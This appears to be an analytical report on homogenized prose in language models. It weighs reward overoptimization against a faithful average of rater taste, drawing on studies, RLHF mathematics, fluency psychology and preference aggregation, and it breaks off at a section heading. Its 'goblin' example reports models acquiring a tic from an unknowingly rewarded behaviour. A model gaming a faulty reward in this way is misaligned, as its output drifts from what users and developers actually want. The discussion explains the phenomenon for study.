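# Homogenized prose in language models: an overoptimized proxy or a faithful average of rater taste

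## The question, and the steps from readers' taste to a model's prose

Homogenized prose is writing that varies less than comparable human writing, either within one language model's outputs or across different models and the people who use them. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to text. The model produces a passage by repeatedly predicting the next chunk from the words so far. Companies that build chat assistants then train the model further to give answers that people choose over others. Critics often blame this later training for the assistants' smooth, familiar prose, but this complaint doesn't explain why the training would have that effect. Training may push too hard on a flawed measure of good writing and produce prose that readers never wanted, or it may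 work as intended and produce the prose that the average reader picks.

Metaphors about time have become the standard example of homogenized prose. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sent the request "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times to each of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river. The next most common comparisons were to a sculptor, with 138, then a pickpocket and a weaver. These counts overlap because some answers gave several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one, 85% used the river.

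The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus, so the count can't settle much by itself. Schaeffer and colleagues note that it is equally consistent with a pathological collapse and a faithful copy of human expression. Human answers to the same request would help distinguish the two, but when the researchers ran a small pilot with crowd workers, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and so reported no human baseline. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, which makes it a favorable example for anyone arguing that models converge.

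### Three kinds of sameness

People who complain that model prose all sounds alike may mean any of three things, and the three needn't share a cause.

The smallest is the tic, a phrase, image or sentence shape that recurs within a piece and again in the next one. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI reports that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, during which it had unknowingly given high rewards to creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the Nerdy personality produced 66.7% of them but only 2.5% of all responses. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. This is a very clear case of a faulty reward,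 but it doesn't follow that the river has the same origin.

A model can also repeat itself at the level of whole pieces. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real users and sampled 50 answers to each from 25 models. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists; identical lists score 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. However, answers to the same request can score this high even when they express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs have a median similarity of about 0.7, and that between 20% and 32% of them pass 0.8. Pairs in the earlier study pass 0.8 two to three times as often, so the repetition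 is real but smaller than the 79% figure suggests.

Convergence can also occur across models or across users, when writing from different sources is similar. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a short description of a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, models from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Convergence across users would occur if a thousand people gave their own drafts to an assistant and got back versions that were more alike than the originals.

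A tic can annoy a reader within a paragraph, but users can't tell from their own conversations that other users are getting similar prose. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the loss of variety after preference training, argues that the problem persists because the default answer gets better and more polished, while the loss shows only across a whole corpus.

### How much sameness there is

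*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026, is the largest study of convergence across users and covers more than 880,000 texts. In the observational part, the researchers tracked Reddit stories, local news on the site Patch and abstracts of computer-science preprints, and computed how much writing complexity varied from text to text each month. After the launch of ChatGPT, the variance trended downwards in all three. The share of texts that a detector flagged as AI-written predicted later falls in variance on Reddit and among the preprints, but not on Patch. This evidence is only suggestive, because the time series are short (83 months at most), the Reddit result relies on a lag of 20 months, and variance among the preprints was already declining before ChatGPT.

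The controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. It had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts, all older than ChatGPT, under neutral instructions such as "rephrase" or "fix the grammar". The reported statistically significant reductions in the variance of writing complexity ranged from 21 to 50%. The largest, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, came when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. But the drop was not statistically significant when Gemini rephrased the same stories, and the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

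Unlike the metaphor studies, this experiment has a human baseline, since every rewritten text can be compared with its original. But the three models are several generations old, and complexity is only one property of prose. Sourati and colleagues also report that the rewrites preserved meaning, because 87% of them scored above 0.95 in embedding similarity to their originals. This may overstate how much meaning survived. In the user study behind *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy use of a model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer.

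The best evidence for current models is *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which first tested what embeddings pick up. Eight annotators judged 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the judgments of meaning and 0.140, not statistically significant, with the judgments of form. The embedding results above may therefore be poor evidence about prose, as opposed to ideas.

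Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 separate measures. They put each measure on a scale where 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 means that they differ as much as answers paired at random. Whole-text embeddings scored 0.905, so the models' answers were similar in meaning. Their wording was less alike, scoring 0.341 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap. Openings and closings scored 0.115 and 0.101, close to random, which means each model has its own way of starting and ending an answer.

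The same split appears over time. Across five families of open models, with one release a year from 2024 to 2026, a single model's answers grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while the distance between models grew on 14 of 21. Embedding distance between models fell by 10%, which fits the popular view that models are converging, but the distance between their closing formulas rose by 169%. Because model sizes and architectures also changed from year to year, Qiu and colleagues treat the trends as descriptive.

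Models became more alike in list use and paragraphing, which weighed heavily in the annotators' judgments of form (the distance in list use fell by 39.8%). Their opening and closing formulas, which hardly affected those judgments, drifted apart. One reading is that shared taste makes models similar in the features raters notice and leaves the rest to each company's habits. This fits the results only loosely, because people also notice length, and the models diverged by 31.5% on length.

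### From a rater's choice to finished prose

To decide whether raters' taste is responsible for homogenized prose, we need to know how that taste gets into the model. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this takes four steps.

Developers start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train the model to imitate good responses to example requests. This turns a system that only continues text into one that answers requests, and it already sets much of the format and style of those answers.

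Next, people called raters judge the model's outputs, usually by choosing the better of two. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on these methods, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Developers collect choices like this because picking the better poem is much easier than writing a better one or saying exactly what makes a poem good.

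The choices then become a score. Developers fit a reward model, a second network that reads a text and returns a single number, so that the numbers predict the choices. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, says that if text A scores r(A) and text B scores r(B), a rater picks A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When two texts have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. If one text leads by a point, its predicted chance rises to about 73%. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of texts that no rater will see.

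Last comes optimization. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model).

The reference model is the starting point for this stage, usually the product of SFT. KL measures how far the trained model has moved from it. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, and average this over answers that the trained model writes. KL is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the trained model favors answers that the reference model would rarely give. The weight β sets how heavily training penalizes this movement, so a lower β lets the model move further from the reference model to increase its reward.

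One variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some developers replace human raters with a judge model, a language model that compares the answers. This report calls all of these methods preference training.

### Where the steps can come apart

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, applies it to RLHF. The reward score is a measurable proxy for what users want, and even a well-trained reward model only correlates with that. If training optimizes the score for long enough, quality can peak and then fall while the score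 keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples. An overoptimized model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of what users want.

For prose, there are four things in play that ought to agree and may not:

- Considered judgment: what readers would count as good writing after thinking it over and reading widely.
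- The average verdict: how the average rater judges a single piece, typically against one alternative.
- The learned reward: the score that the reward model gives the piece.
- The finished prose: what the trained model actually writes.

The Goodhart answer is that the learned reward differed from the raters' average verdict, and optimization exaggerated the difference in the finished prose. Raters liked some clear, polished writing, the reward model learned a rough version of that preference, and training pushed it to an extreme that the raters themselves would reject. The goblin example fits this account.

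If homogenized prose is a faithful average of rater taste, the learned reward tracks the raters' average verdict well enough, the finished prose follows it, and the gap is between that verdict and considered judgment. For instance, raters may lean towards the more predictable of two otherwise equal texts. Lambert comes close to this view in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, where he describes models that appeal to broad audiences and argues that writing wonderfully would take a strong personality instead. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments for each example and found that raters often split, so a model could match the average verdict but agree with few actual people.

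Both answers are Goodhart's law in the loose sense, because a rater's choice between two poems is itself only a measure of good writing. The narrower definition of the law is more useful because the remedies differ. Better fitting to the raters closes a gap between their choices and the reward, but closing a gap between their choices and considered judgment requires other raters or other questions. Both answers can be partly true, so the question is how much of the sameness each explains.

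Some of the sameness may come from neither an overoptimized proxy nor a faithful average of rater taste. Even an accurate reward can narrow prose if training concentrates on the few kinds of text that score highest, and some narrowing happens before any reward is used. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured how alike a model's answers were after each stage of training in two open model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Most of the similarity was already there after SFT, and DPO added only a little. In a follow-up, they fine-tuned a base model, which had only learned to predict text, on just under a thousand examples that included one deliberately odd metaphor per topic, such as a sandwich for time. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still gave a river in 48% of its answers, although it did learn the odd metaphor after five to seven repetitions.

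Qiu and colleagues studied the same two families and found a larger role for preference training. They measured the distance between the models, whereas Fortier and colleagues looked within each one. The embedding distance fell by about a third, from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO. Both results can be true if each model narrows early and preference training then makes the narrowed models more alike, at least in meaning. Two families are a small sample to generalize from. Raters also influence models before preference training because, as *Generative AI mode collapse* points out, developers often train new models on text from ChatGPT, and the new models pick up its style.

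The Goodhart and faithful-average answers make different predictions, and the cleaner test is to show the most heavily trained prose to fresh raters from the same pool. Collecting more data from the same raters is less decisive. More choices help if the reward model went wrong because it saw too few of them, but not if its design can't capture the raters' preferences. So if extra data doesn't help, that is only weak evidence against the Goodhart answer.

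| Experiment | Goodhart answer | Faithful-average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh raters from the same pool compare the most heavily trained prose with less heavily trained prose | They reject the most heavily trained prose | They keep choosing it |
| Developers collect more choices from the same raters and refit the reward model | It helps: the prose moves back towards what those raters like | It doesn't help: the reward already matched those raters |

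## What raters reward when they compare two pieces of writing

Both the Goodhart and faithful-average explanations start from what raters choose. Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have encountered before and things they can take in easily. If this holds for prose, raters will tend to prefer writing that resembles what they have already read, and a reward model that accurately predicts their choices will score that writing higher.

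### Why easy reading can feel like good writing

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) proposed that repeated contact with a thing is enough by itself to make people like it more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Part of his evidence was that common words tend to have more pleasant associations than rare ones, but this correlation is hard to interpret because people may talk more about pleasant things. His stronger evidence came from experiments that controlled how often participants saw particular nonsense words and symbols. More exposure made these meaningless items seem more positive.

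One explanation is that repetition makes a thing easier to process, and people take this ease, which psychologists call processing fluency, as a sign that they like the thing. If the explanation is right, anything else that makes a thing easier to process should also make people like it more. *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments* (1998) reports three experiments that tested this with 109 participants. People judged a picture prettier if a matching image came just before it. They also preferred images that contrasted more sharply with the background and images that stayed on the screen longer. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) extends the idea to beauty in general, and includes among the sources of fluency prototypicality, which is how close a thing comes to the usual example of its kind.

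Pictures are very different from prose. The closest psychological concept for prose is conceptual fluency, the ease of processing meaning. *Sounds easy, looks nice*, a study of how fluency carries over from sounds to objects, gives the example of an experiment that placed words in sentences that either did or didn't make them predictable. A language model's probabilities measure something close to this predictability.

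The format of the question may also matter, because raters usually see two texts together. Forster, Gerger and Leder (2015), in *Everything's Relative?*, showed 97 people simple line drawings of high or low clarity. Participants found the clearer drawings easier to process whether or not they saw both kinds, but liked them more only when they saw both. If the same is true of prose, asking raters to choose the better of two texts would bring out a preference for easy reading that asking them to judge one text alone might miss.

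The mere exposure effect has replicated well, but only under certain conditions. According to *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor’s initial pleasantness*, hundreds of experiments have reproduced it, but the vast majority of the data come from neutral, meaningless images. de Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, found that exposure increased liking only when participants consciously saw the images, contrary to earlier claims. In *When twice is better than once*, repeating an item increased liking only when other items came in between. In one experiment in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, 24 participants rated portraits twice and showed no exposure effect, although they preferred the easier portraits both times.

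Most of these conditions pose no problem for raters, who read consciously and have seen familiar phrasing at intervals over many years. The exception is neutrality, because a story has meaning and may bore its reader. Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, point out that some studies find people like easy things more, while others find they like them less. They suggest that "liking" mixes two responses, pleasure and interest, and that the response depends on whether people process a work automatically or deliberately. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* adds evidence that people sometimes appreciate art more when it is harder to take in. So psychology gives good reason to expect raters to favor familiar prose when they judge quickly, and weaker reason when they take their time.

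### Measuring the preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, turned this psychology into a formula and tested it on ratings of AI answers. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here x is a request and y is an answer to it. r_true is the answer's "true task utility", or how well it does the job. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model gives to the answer. Zhang and colleagues use this to measure typicality because base models learn to predict huge amounts of ordinary text. The noise term ε(x) depends only on the request, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same request. α is the weight on typicality. If α is positive and two answers have the same true utility, raters will tend to prefer the one to which a base model gives the higher probability.

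To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They treated correctness as the true utility and helpfulness as the reward. From the training set, they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request in which both answers had the same correctness score. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token (a short chunk of text) under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to see how well the difference in log-probability predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness score. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

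A coefficient of 0.57 means that if one answer's average log-probability is higher by 1, making its tokens about 2.7 times as probable on average, it has a predicted 64% chance of getting the higher helpfulness score. Most pairs differ by less than that. For a pair that differs by one standard deviation, the more typical answer wins about 59% of the time with Llama's probabilities and 60% with GLM's. The effect is very unlikely to be chance (p < 10⁻¹⁴), but it is modest, and raters often prefer the less typical answer.

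Zhang and colleagues also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, including those with unequal correctness scores, and adjusted for the difference in correctness. This gave an α of 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM.

There are some reasons to be careful with these numbers:

- Raters scored the answers one at a time, and the researchers formed the pairs afterwards. The test therefore doesn't show what raters do when they compare two texts directly. If the line-drawing result carries over, the preference could be stronger there.
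- The regressions have no term for length. If raters reward longer answers for being thorough, and longer answers are also more predictable per token, some of the effect of length will show up as typicality.
- The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which falls with every added word, but the test uses the average per token. The estimates therefore show which way raters lean, and we can't simply put 0.57 into the formula as its α.

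Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, encountered the length problem when they measured how predictable AI stories are. The opening tokens of a text are hard to predict because nothing before them indicates the subject, so very short texts get high surprise scores merely for being short. A one-word story, "Silence," scored 6.2 on their scale, while the base models' stories averaged around 2. To correct for this, they put the writing prompt in front of each story. Zhang and colleagues' formula also takes the request into account, which should remove much of this distortion. But Nik Khah and Bahreini still held length constant when they tested whether judge models prefer predictable stories.

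Zhang and colleagues' second piece of evidence is weaker. They took 2,500 preference pairs from each of four datasets and checked how often five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The rate ranged from about 52% to 62%. The pairs aren't matched on correctness, so a typical answer may have won because it was right. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made the choices, so that result doesn't measure human taste.

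### Bias or taste

Zhang and colleagues call the preference "typicality bias", but whether raters are making a mistake depends on what we count as true utility. The HelpSteer test uses the correctness score, and a correct answer can still be rambling or full of jargon. If a rater gives a higher helpfulness score to whichever of two correct answers is easier to read, and easier answers tend to be more predictable, α comes out positive even though the rater has made no mistake.

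The algebra also implies that no quantity of ratings can tell us whether the preference for typical answers is a bias. If we define a new utility u(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x), which treats typicality as one of the things that make an answer good, the formula becomes r = u + ε. This has no bias term but predicts exactly the same ratings. To decide, we need an outside standard, such as what the same readers would choose after more time or more reading. Calling the preference a bias assumes that readers would, on reflection, be indifferent to typicality when answers are equally correct, which is what the two sides would disagree about.

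The reward model reflects the raters' preferences accurately in both cases. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, note that a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the preference for conventional answers, and training then makes those answers even more common. So even if the preference is a bias, it fits the faithful-average explanation rather than the Goodhart one.

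The best argument for calling it a mistake is that fluency also affects judgments that have a right answer. *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) reviews research in which people were more likely to believe a statement when it was easy to perceive, even though ease of perception has no bearing on truth. A rater could likewise give an assistant's answer a higher correctness score because it reads smoothly. Zhang and colleagues' matching would then hide part of the problem, since some of the pairs with equal scores wouldn't be equally correct.

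The best argument for calling the preference for probable text a taste rather than a bias is that improbable text is often bad. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* had participants rate the quality of human and AI texts in ten matched sets. They saw no difference in six sets, preferred the human text in one, and preferred the AI text in the other three, where the human text was informal and had noticeable typos and incomplete sentences. Most people would call a dislike of typos a taste. Similarly, Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which making a model's word choices more random barely increased how novel people found the writing but made it noticeably less coherent.

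They also cite evidence that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the probability range. At the improbable end, text is garbled, and raters are right to prefer something more typical. At the probable end, it becomes repetitive or clichéd, and a preference for still more typical text would be much harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues' formula has a single α, so it assumes that the preference for typical text is equally strong across the whole range. An estimate of 0.57 could come entirely from raters penalizing muddled answers, even if they don't like clichés.

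For assistant answers, I'd expect taste to explain much of the result, because clarity is part of being helpful.

The question is still open for fiction, because stories have no correctness score to match on and a story can be clear but dull. A better test would have people compare stories of similar length and clarity, and would check whether their preference for typical text levels off or reverses among the most predictable stories.

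### Lay readers and trained readers

Another way to find considered judgment is to ask people who have read and written a great deal. If they share the average rater's preference for familiar prose, it looks more like a taste, but if they reject it, the difference at least needs explaining.

Early studies often used only lay readers. Porter and Machery (2024) found that non-expert readers rated ChatGPT's poems above poems by well-known poets, and suggested that this was partly because the AI poems were easier to understand. The finding fits the fluency account, but the study had no expert readers, so it can't show whether judgment changes with experience.

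Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed the same passages to both groups. They recruited 28 writers from top American MFA programs in creative writing to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, including 20 sample excerpts from each author. This gave 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI excerpt.

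Three of the MFA writers and 19 college-educated readers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific then judged each pair without knowing which excerpt was which. They chose the better-written excerpt and, in a separate task, the one closer to the original author's style. The MFA writers never judged their own work.

On writing quality, trained readers favored the human excerpts and lay readers favored the AI excerpts. Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios of 0.13 for trained readers and 1.82 for lay readers, where 1 means no preference and numbers below 1 favor the human excerpts. Because every pair has exactly one winner, each ratio is the square of the ordinary odds and looks more extreme than the choices behind it. Trained readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, and lay readers about 57%. On style, trained readers again favored the human excerpts, with a ratio of 0.16, while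 lay readers had no significant preference.

Trained readers also agreed with each other more than lay readers did. Fleiss' kappa for quality was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among lay readers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So the lay preference for AI prose is an average over people who hardly agree on individual pairs.

The trained readers all came from similar programs, and the human excerpts they preferred came from writers with the same training. Their agreement could therefore partly reflect a house style. What they have read could make literary prose feel familiar to them, just as ordinary prose feels familiar to everyone else. So their preference doesn't by itself show that they noticed flaws in the fluent prose, or that lay readers would notice them if they knew more.

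The trained readers may also have been reacting to signs of AI writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the AI excerpts, and the higher an excerpt's detection score, the less likely trained readers were to choose it. Lay readers didn't penalize these excerpts. The density of clichés accounted for only 16.4% of the link between detection scores and the trained readers' choices. The study didn't measure how predictable the excerpts were to a base model, so it connects to typicality only indirectly.

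*NarrativeLoom* (2026) compared stories that people wrote with two AI tools: an ordinary chatbot and NarrativeLoom, a system in which several AI personas improvise with the user. Four creative writing experts chose the NarrativeLoom stories in 38 out of 40 comparisons. One of them called the chatbot stories "kind of predictable", and another said that NarrativeLoom's were less clichéd. This is evidence that experts dislike predictable stories even when they aren't choosing between a person and a model. But four people is a small panel, and they also praised the characters' psychological depth, so unpredictability may not be the main reason for their choices.

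### Who rates, for how long and for what pay

The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues can't separate the effect of expertise from the effects of pay and effort. The MFA writers earned $7.50 per quality comparison, while lay readers earned about $15 an hour and would have needed half an hour on a single pair to earn as much. Both groups had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, which probably made them more careful than raters who only click a button. The study also excluded participants who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. This is a lenient cutoff, since the two excerpts could be up to 450 words each, and reading 900 words in that time would take a speed of 1,800 words a minute.

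The raters in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) didn't agree, despite some training and modest pay. They were seven English and psychology undergraduates, chosen from 70 applicants and taught a scale for psychological depth, which covers qualities like authenticity and empathy. Each student compared 60 pairs of AI stories over seven days for $100. Each pair had one story from a reasoning model, which has extra training in working through a problem before it answers, and one from an older or simpler model by the same company.

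The students' agreement was 0.070 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale similar to kappa. Individual students chose the reasoning model's story between 36.7% and 80% of the time. The researchers checked the quality of the students' work and concluded that they disagreed because their tastes differed. An earlier study with the same scale found moderately reliable ratings, but its stories differed more in quality. Raters seem to agree when one piece is clearly worse and disagree when both are competent, and developers increasingly have to compare competent pieces.

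Despite the disagreement, the students tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences. Of the surface features that the researchers measured, sentence length correlated most strongly with the students' overall preferences (r = −0.59). That could mean that easy reading sways people or that they like clear prose. A judge model that the researchers had tuned to match earlier human ratings chose the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while the students chose it in 55.2% of their votes. So replacing human readers with a judge model can change the result at least as much as replacing one group of readers with another.

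| Readers | What they compared | Pay | Agreement (0 = chance) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 MFA writers, in Chakrabarty and colleagues | Excerpts by MFA writers and by prompted AI models | $7.50 per quality comparison | 0.41 | Chose AI about 27% of the time |
| 516 lay readers, in Chakrabarty and colleagues | The same excerpts | About $15 an hour | 0.08 | Chose AI about 57% of the time |
| 7 trained students, in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Stories by reasoning and non-reasoning models | About $1.67 per pair | 0.07 | Chose the reasoning model 55.2% of the time |

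The lay result is unlikely to be a quirk of one sample. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2026 quiz in *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. That's a small majority, and newspaper readers who choose to take a quiz aren't a random sample either, but their preference matches that of the Prolific readers.

This makes "average rater taste" less definite than it sounds. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of Korean essays, treats human ratings as the product of a particular group of readers and procedure. An accurate reward model trained on the Prolific readers' preferences for these excerpts would have learned to favor the AI prose, while an equally accurate one trained on the MFA writers' preferences would have learned the opposite. This is why some people propose training on expert judgments.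 To find out whether the lay readers' preference is a mistake by their own standards, researchers could pay the same people to reread the same pairs slowly and count how many change their minds.

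## How many raters' choices become one reward

The lay readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study hardly agreed on individual excerpts, but on average they preferred the AI prose. Preference training depends on similar averages, because a reward model learns from many raters, who may want quite different things, and gives each text a single score. Depending on how the model combines the raters' choices, it could fit them perfectly and still favor familiar prose, even if few of the raters like that prose best.

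### Fitting one set of scores to many raters

To fit the Bradley-Terry scores, developers look for the ones that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each pair of texts, A and B, contributes a loss:

−p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P).

Here p is the share of raters who chose A over B, and P is the share that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the current scores. The loss for a pair is lowest when P equals p. If 60% of raters chose A, the best fit for that pair makes A's score higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss over all pairs.

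This makes sense for one person whose judgment wavers, because someone who picks A only 60% of the time probably likes the two texts about equally. With a crowd, 60% could mean that every rater leans slightly towards A, or that 60% of raters firmly prefer A and the other 40% just as firmly prefer B. The fitted scores are the same in both cases.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks texts by Borda count when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model, such as who the rater is. Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by how often, on average, they beat the others.

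At the best fit, no small change to any score can lower the loss, so each text's predicted shares against all its rivals must add up to the same total as its actual shares. Suppose text A has a higher score than text B. A higher score raises the predicted share against every rival, so A's predicted total is higher than B's. Because the predicted and actual totals match, A's actual total must be higher too.

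The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give any text any score. Real datasets have only a few choices per pair, and developers decide which texts go into the comparisons. A text's score then reflects how often raters preferred it to the texts shown beside it.

### Three styles and one winner

Suppose that raters compare passages in three styles, and that their tastes divide like this:

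| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Spare | Familiar | Ornate |
| 40% | Ornate | Familiar | Spare |
| 10% | Familiar | Spare | Ornate |
| 10% | Familiar | Ornate | Spare |

Raters prefer familiar prose to spare prose by 60 to 40, because everyone who ranks familiar or ornate prose first also ranks familiar above spare. They prefer familiar to ornate prose by the same margin, and they split evenly between spare and ornate. Familiar prose therefore has a Borda count of 0.60, and the other two styles each have (0.40 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.45. (Siththaranjan and colleagues' formula also counts a tie between each option and itself, which changes the numbers to 0.57 and 0.47 but not the order.) Familiar prose gets the highest score, although four raters in five prefer another style.

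If familiar prose scores 0.41 and the other two styles score 0, the Bradley-Terry model predicts all three percentages exactly. New raters from the same pool would also choose the familiar passage 60% of the time, so the faithful-average explanation passes its main test. If training then concentrates on the highest-scoring style, nearly all of the language model's prose will be in the familiar style.

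Whether this combines the raters' tastes faithfully depends on what we want from it. A committee that had to pick one style for everyone might reasonably choose familiar prose, because it wins every head-to-head vote and nobody ranks it last. But a language model doesn't have to write in one style for everyone. The "average rater" likes familiar prose best, but only a fifth of the actual raters do, and every other style has more first choices.

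A developer also can't detect this from the percentages. A second crowd would produce exactly the same percentages if every rater had the same mild taste, picking familiar prose over either rival 60% of the time and having no preference between spare and ornate. In that crowd, everyone does slightly prefer familiar prose. To tell the two crowds apart, the developer would need to know which choices came from the same person.

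In other cases Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank spare prose first, familiar second and ornate last, while 40% rank familiar first, ornate second and spare last. Spare prose beats both rivals by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 0.60. Familiar prose loses to spare prose but beats ornate prose with every rater, so its Borda count is (0.40 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.70. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry model will therefore score familiar prose above spare prose and predict that about 58% of raters will choose familiar over spare, when only 40% do.

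This error would fit the Goodhart explanation, because the learned reward differs from the raters' verdict and new raters would reveal the difference. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix it, but removing ornate prose from the comparisons would, so the winner can depend on which weak alternatives the developers include.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who love spare prose claimed to prefer ornate prose to familiar prose, the Borda count of familiar prose would fall to 0.40 and spare prose would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this weakness is well known in the study of voting. Crowd workers probably don't know enough about other raters to exploit it, but an organized group of users who rate a chatbot's answers might.

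### When strength of liking counts

A choice between two passages shows which one a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count is the same as scoring each text by the share of texts that a rater likes less, then averaging those scores over raters. A rater who strongly prefers spare prose therefore counts the same as one who slightly prefers it.

In the three-style example, suppose each rater's first choice is worth 10 points to them and their last choice 0. Borda count is equivalent to giving the second choice 5 points, so familiar prose averages 6.0 and the other two styles 4.5 each. If the second choice is worth only 2 points, familiar prose averages 3.6 and the others 4.2 each. The order changes when a second choice is worth less than about 2.9 points. The same pairwise choices are therefore consistent with familiar prose being either the best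 or the worst style on average.

The researchers give a more serious example, in which a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the grant. In prose, the equivalent minority would be readers who care a lot about unusual writing. But the researchers also warn that favoring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

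Pairwise choices rank texts by average liking when raters' opinions vary around the average in the same way for every text, as they would if disagreement were random noise. This seems unlikely for style, because ornate prose probably divides readers more than familiar prose does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can recover average liking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

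Developers could ask raters for scores instead, since ordinary regression on scores does recover the average. But people use scales differently, so one rater's 5 may be another's 3. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) dealt with this by rescaling each reader's scores to run from 0 to 1. That removes differences in how people use the scale, but also any real difference in how much they care. Even with more data, the developer still has to decide how to compare one person's liking with another's.

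### How much raters disagree about writing

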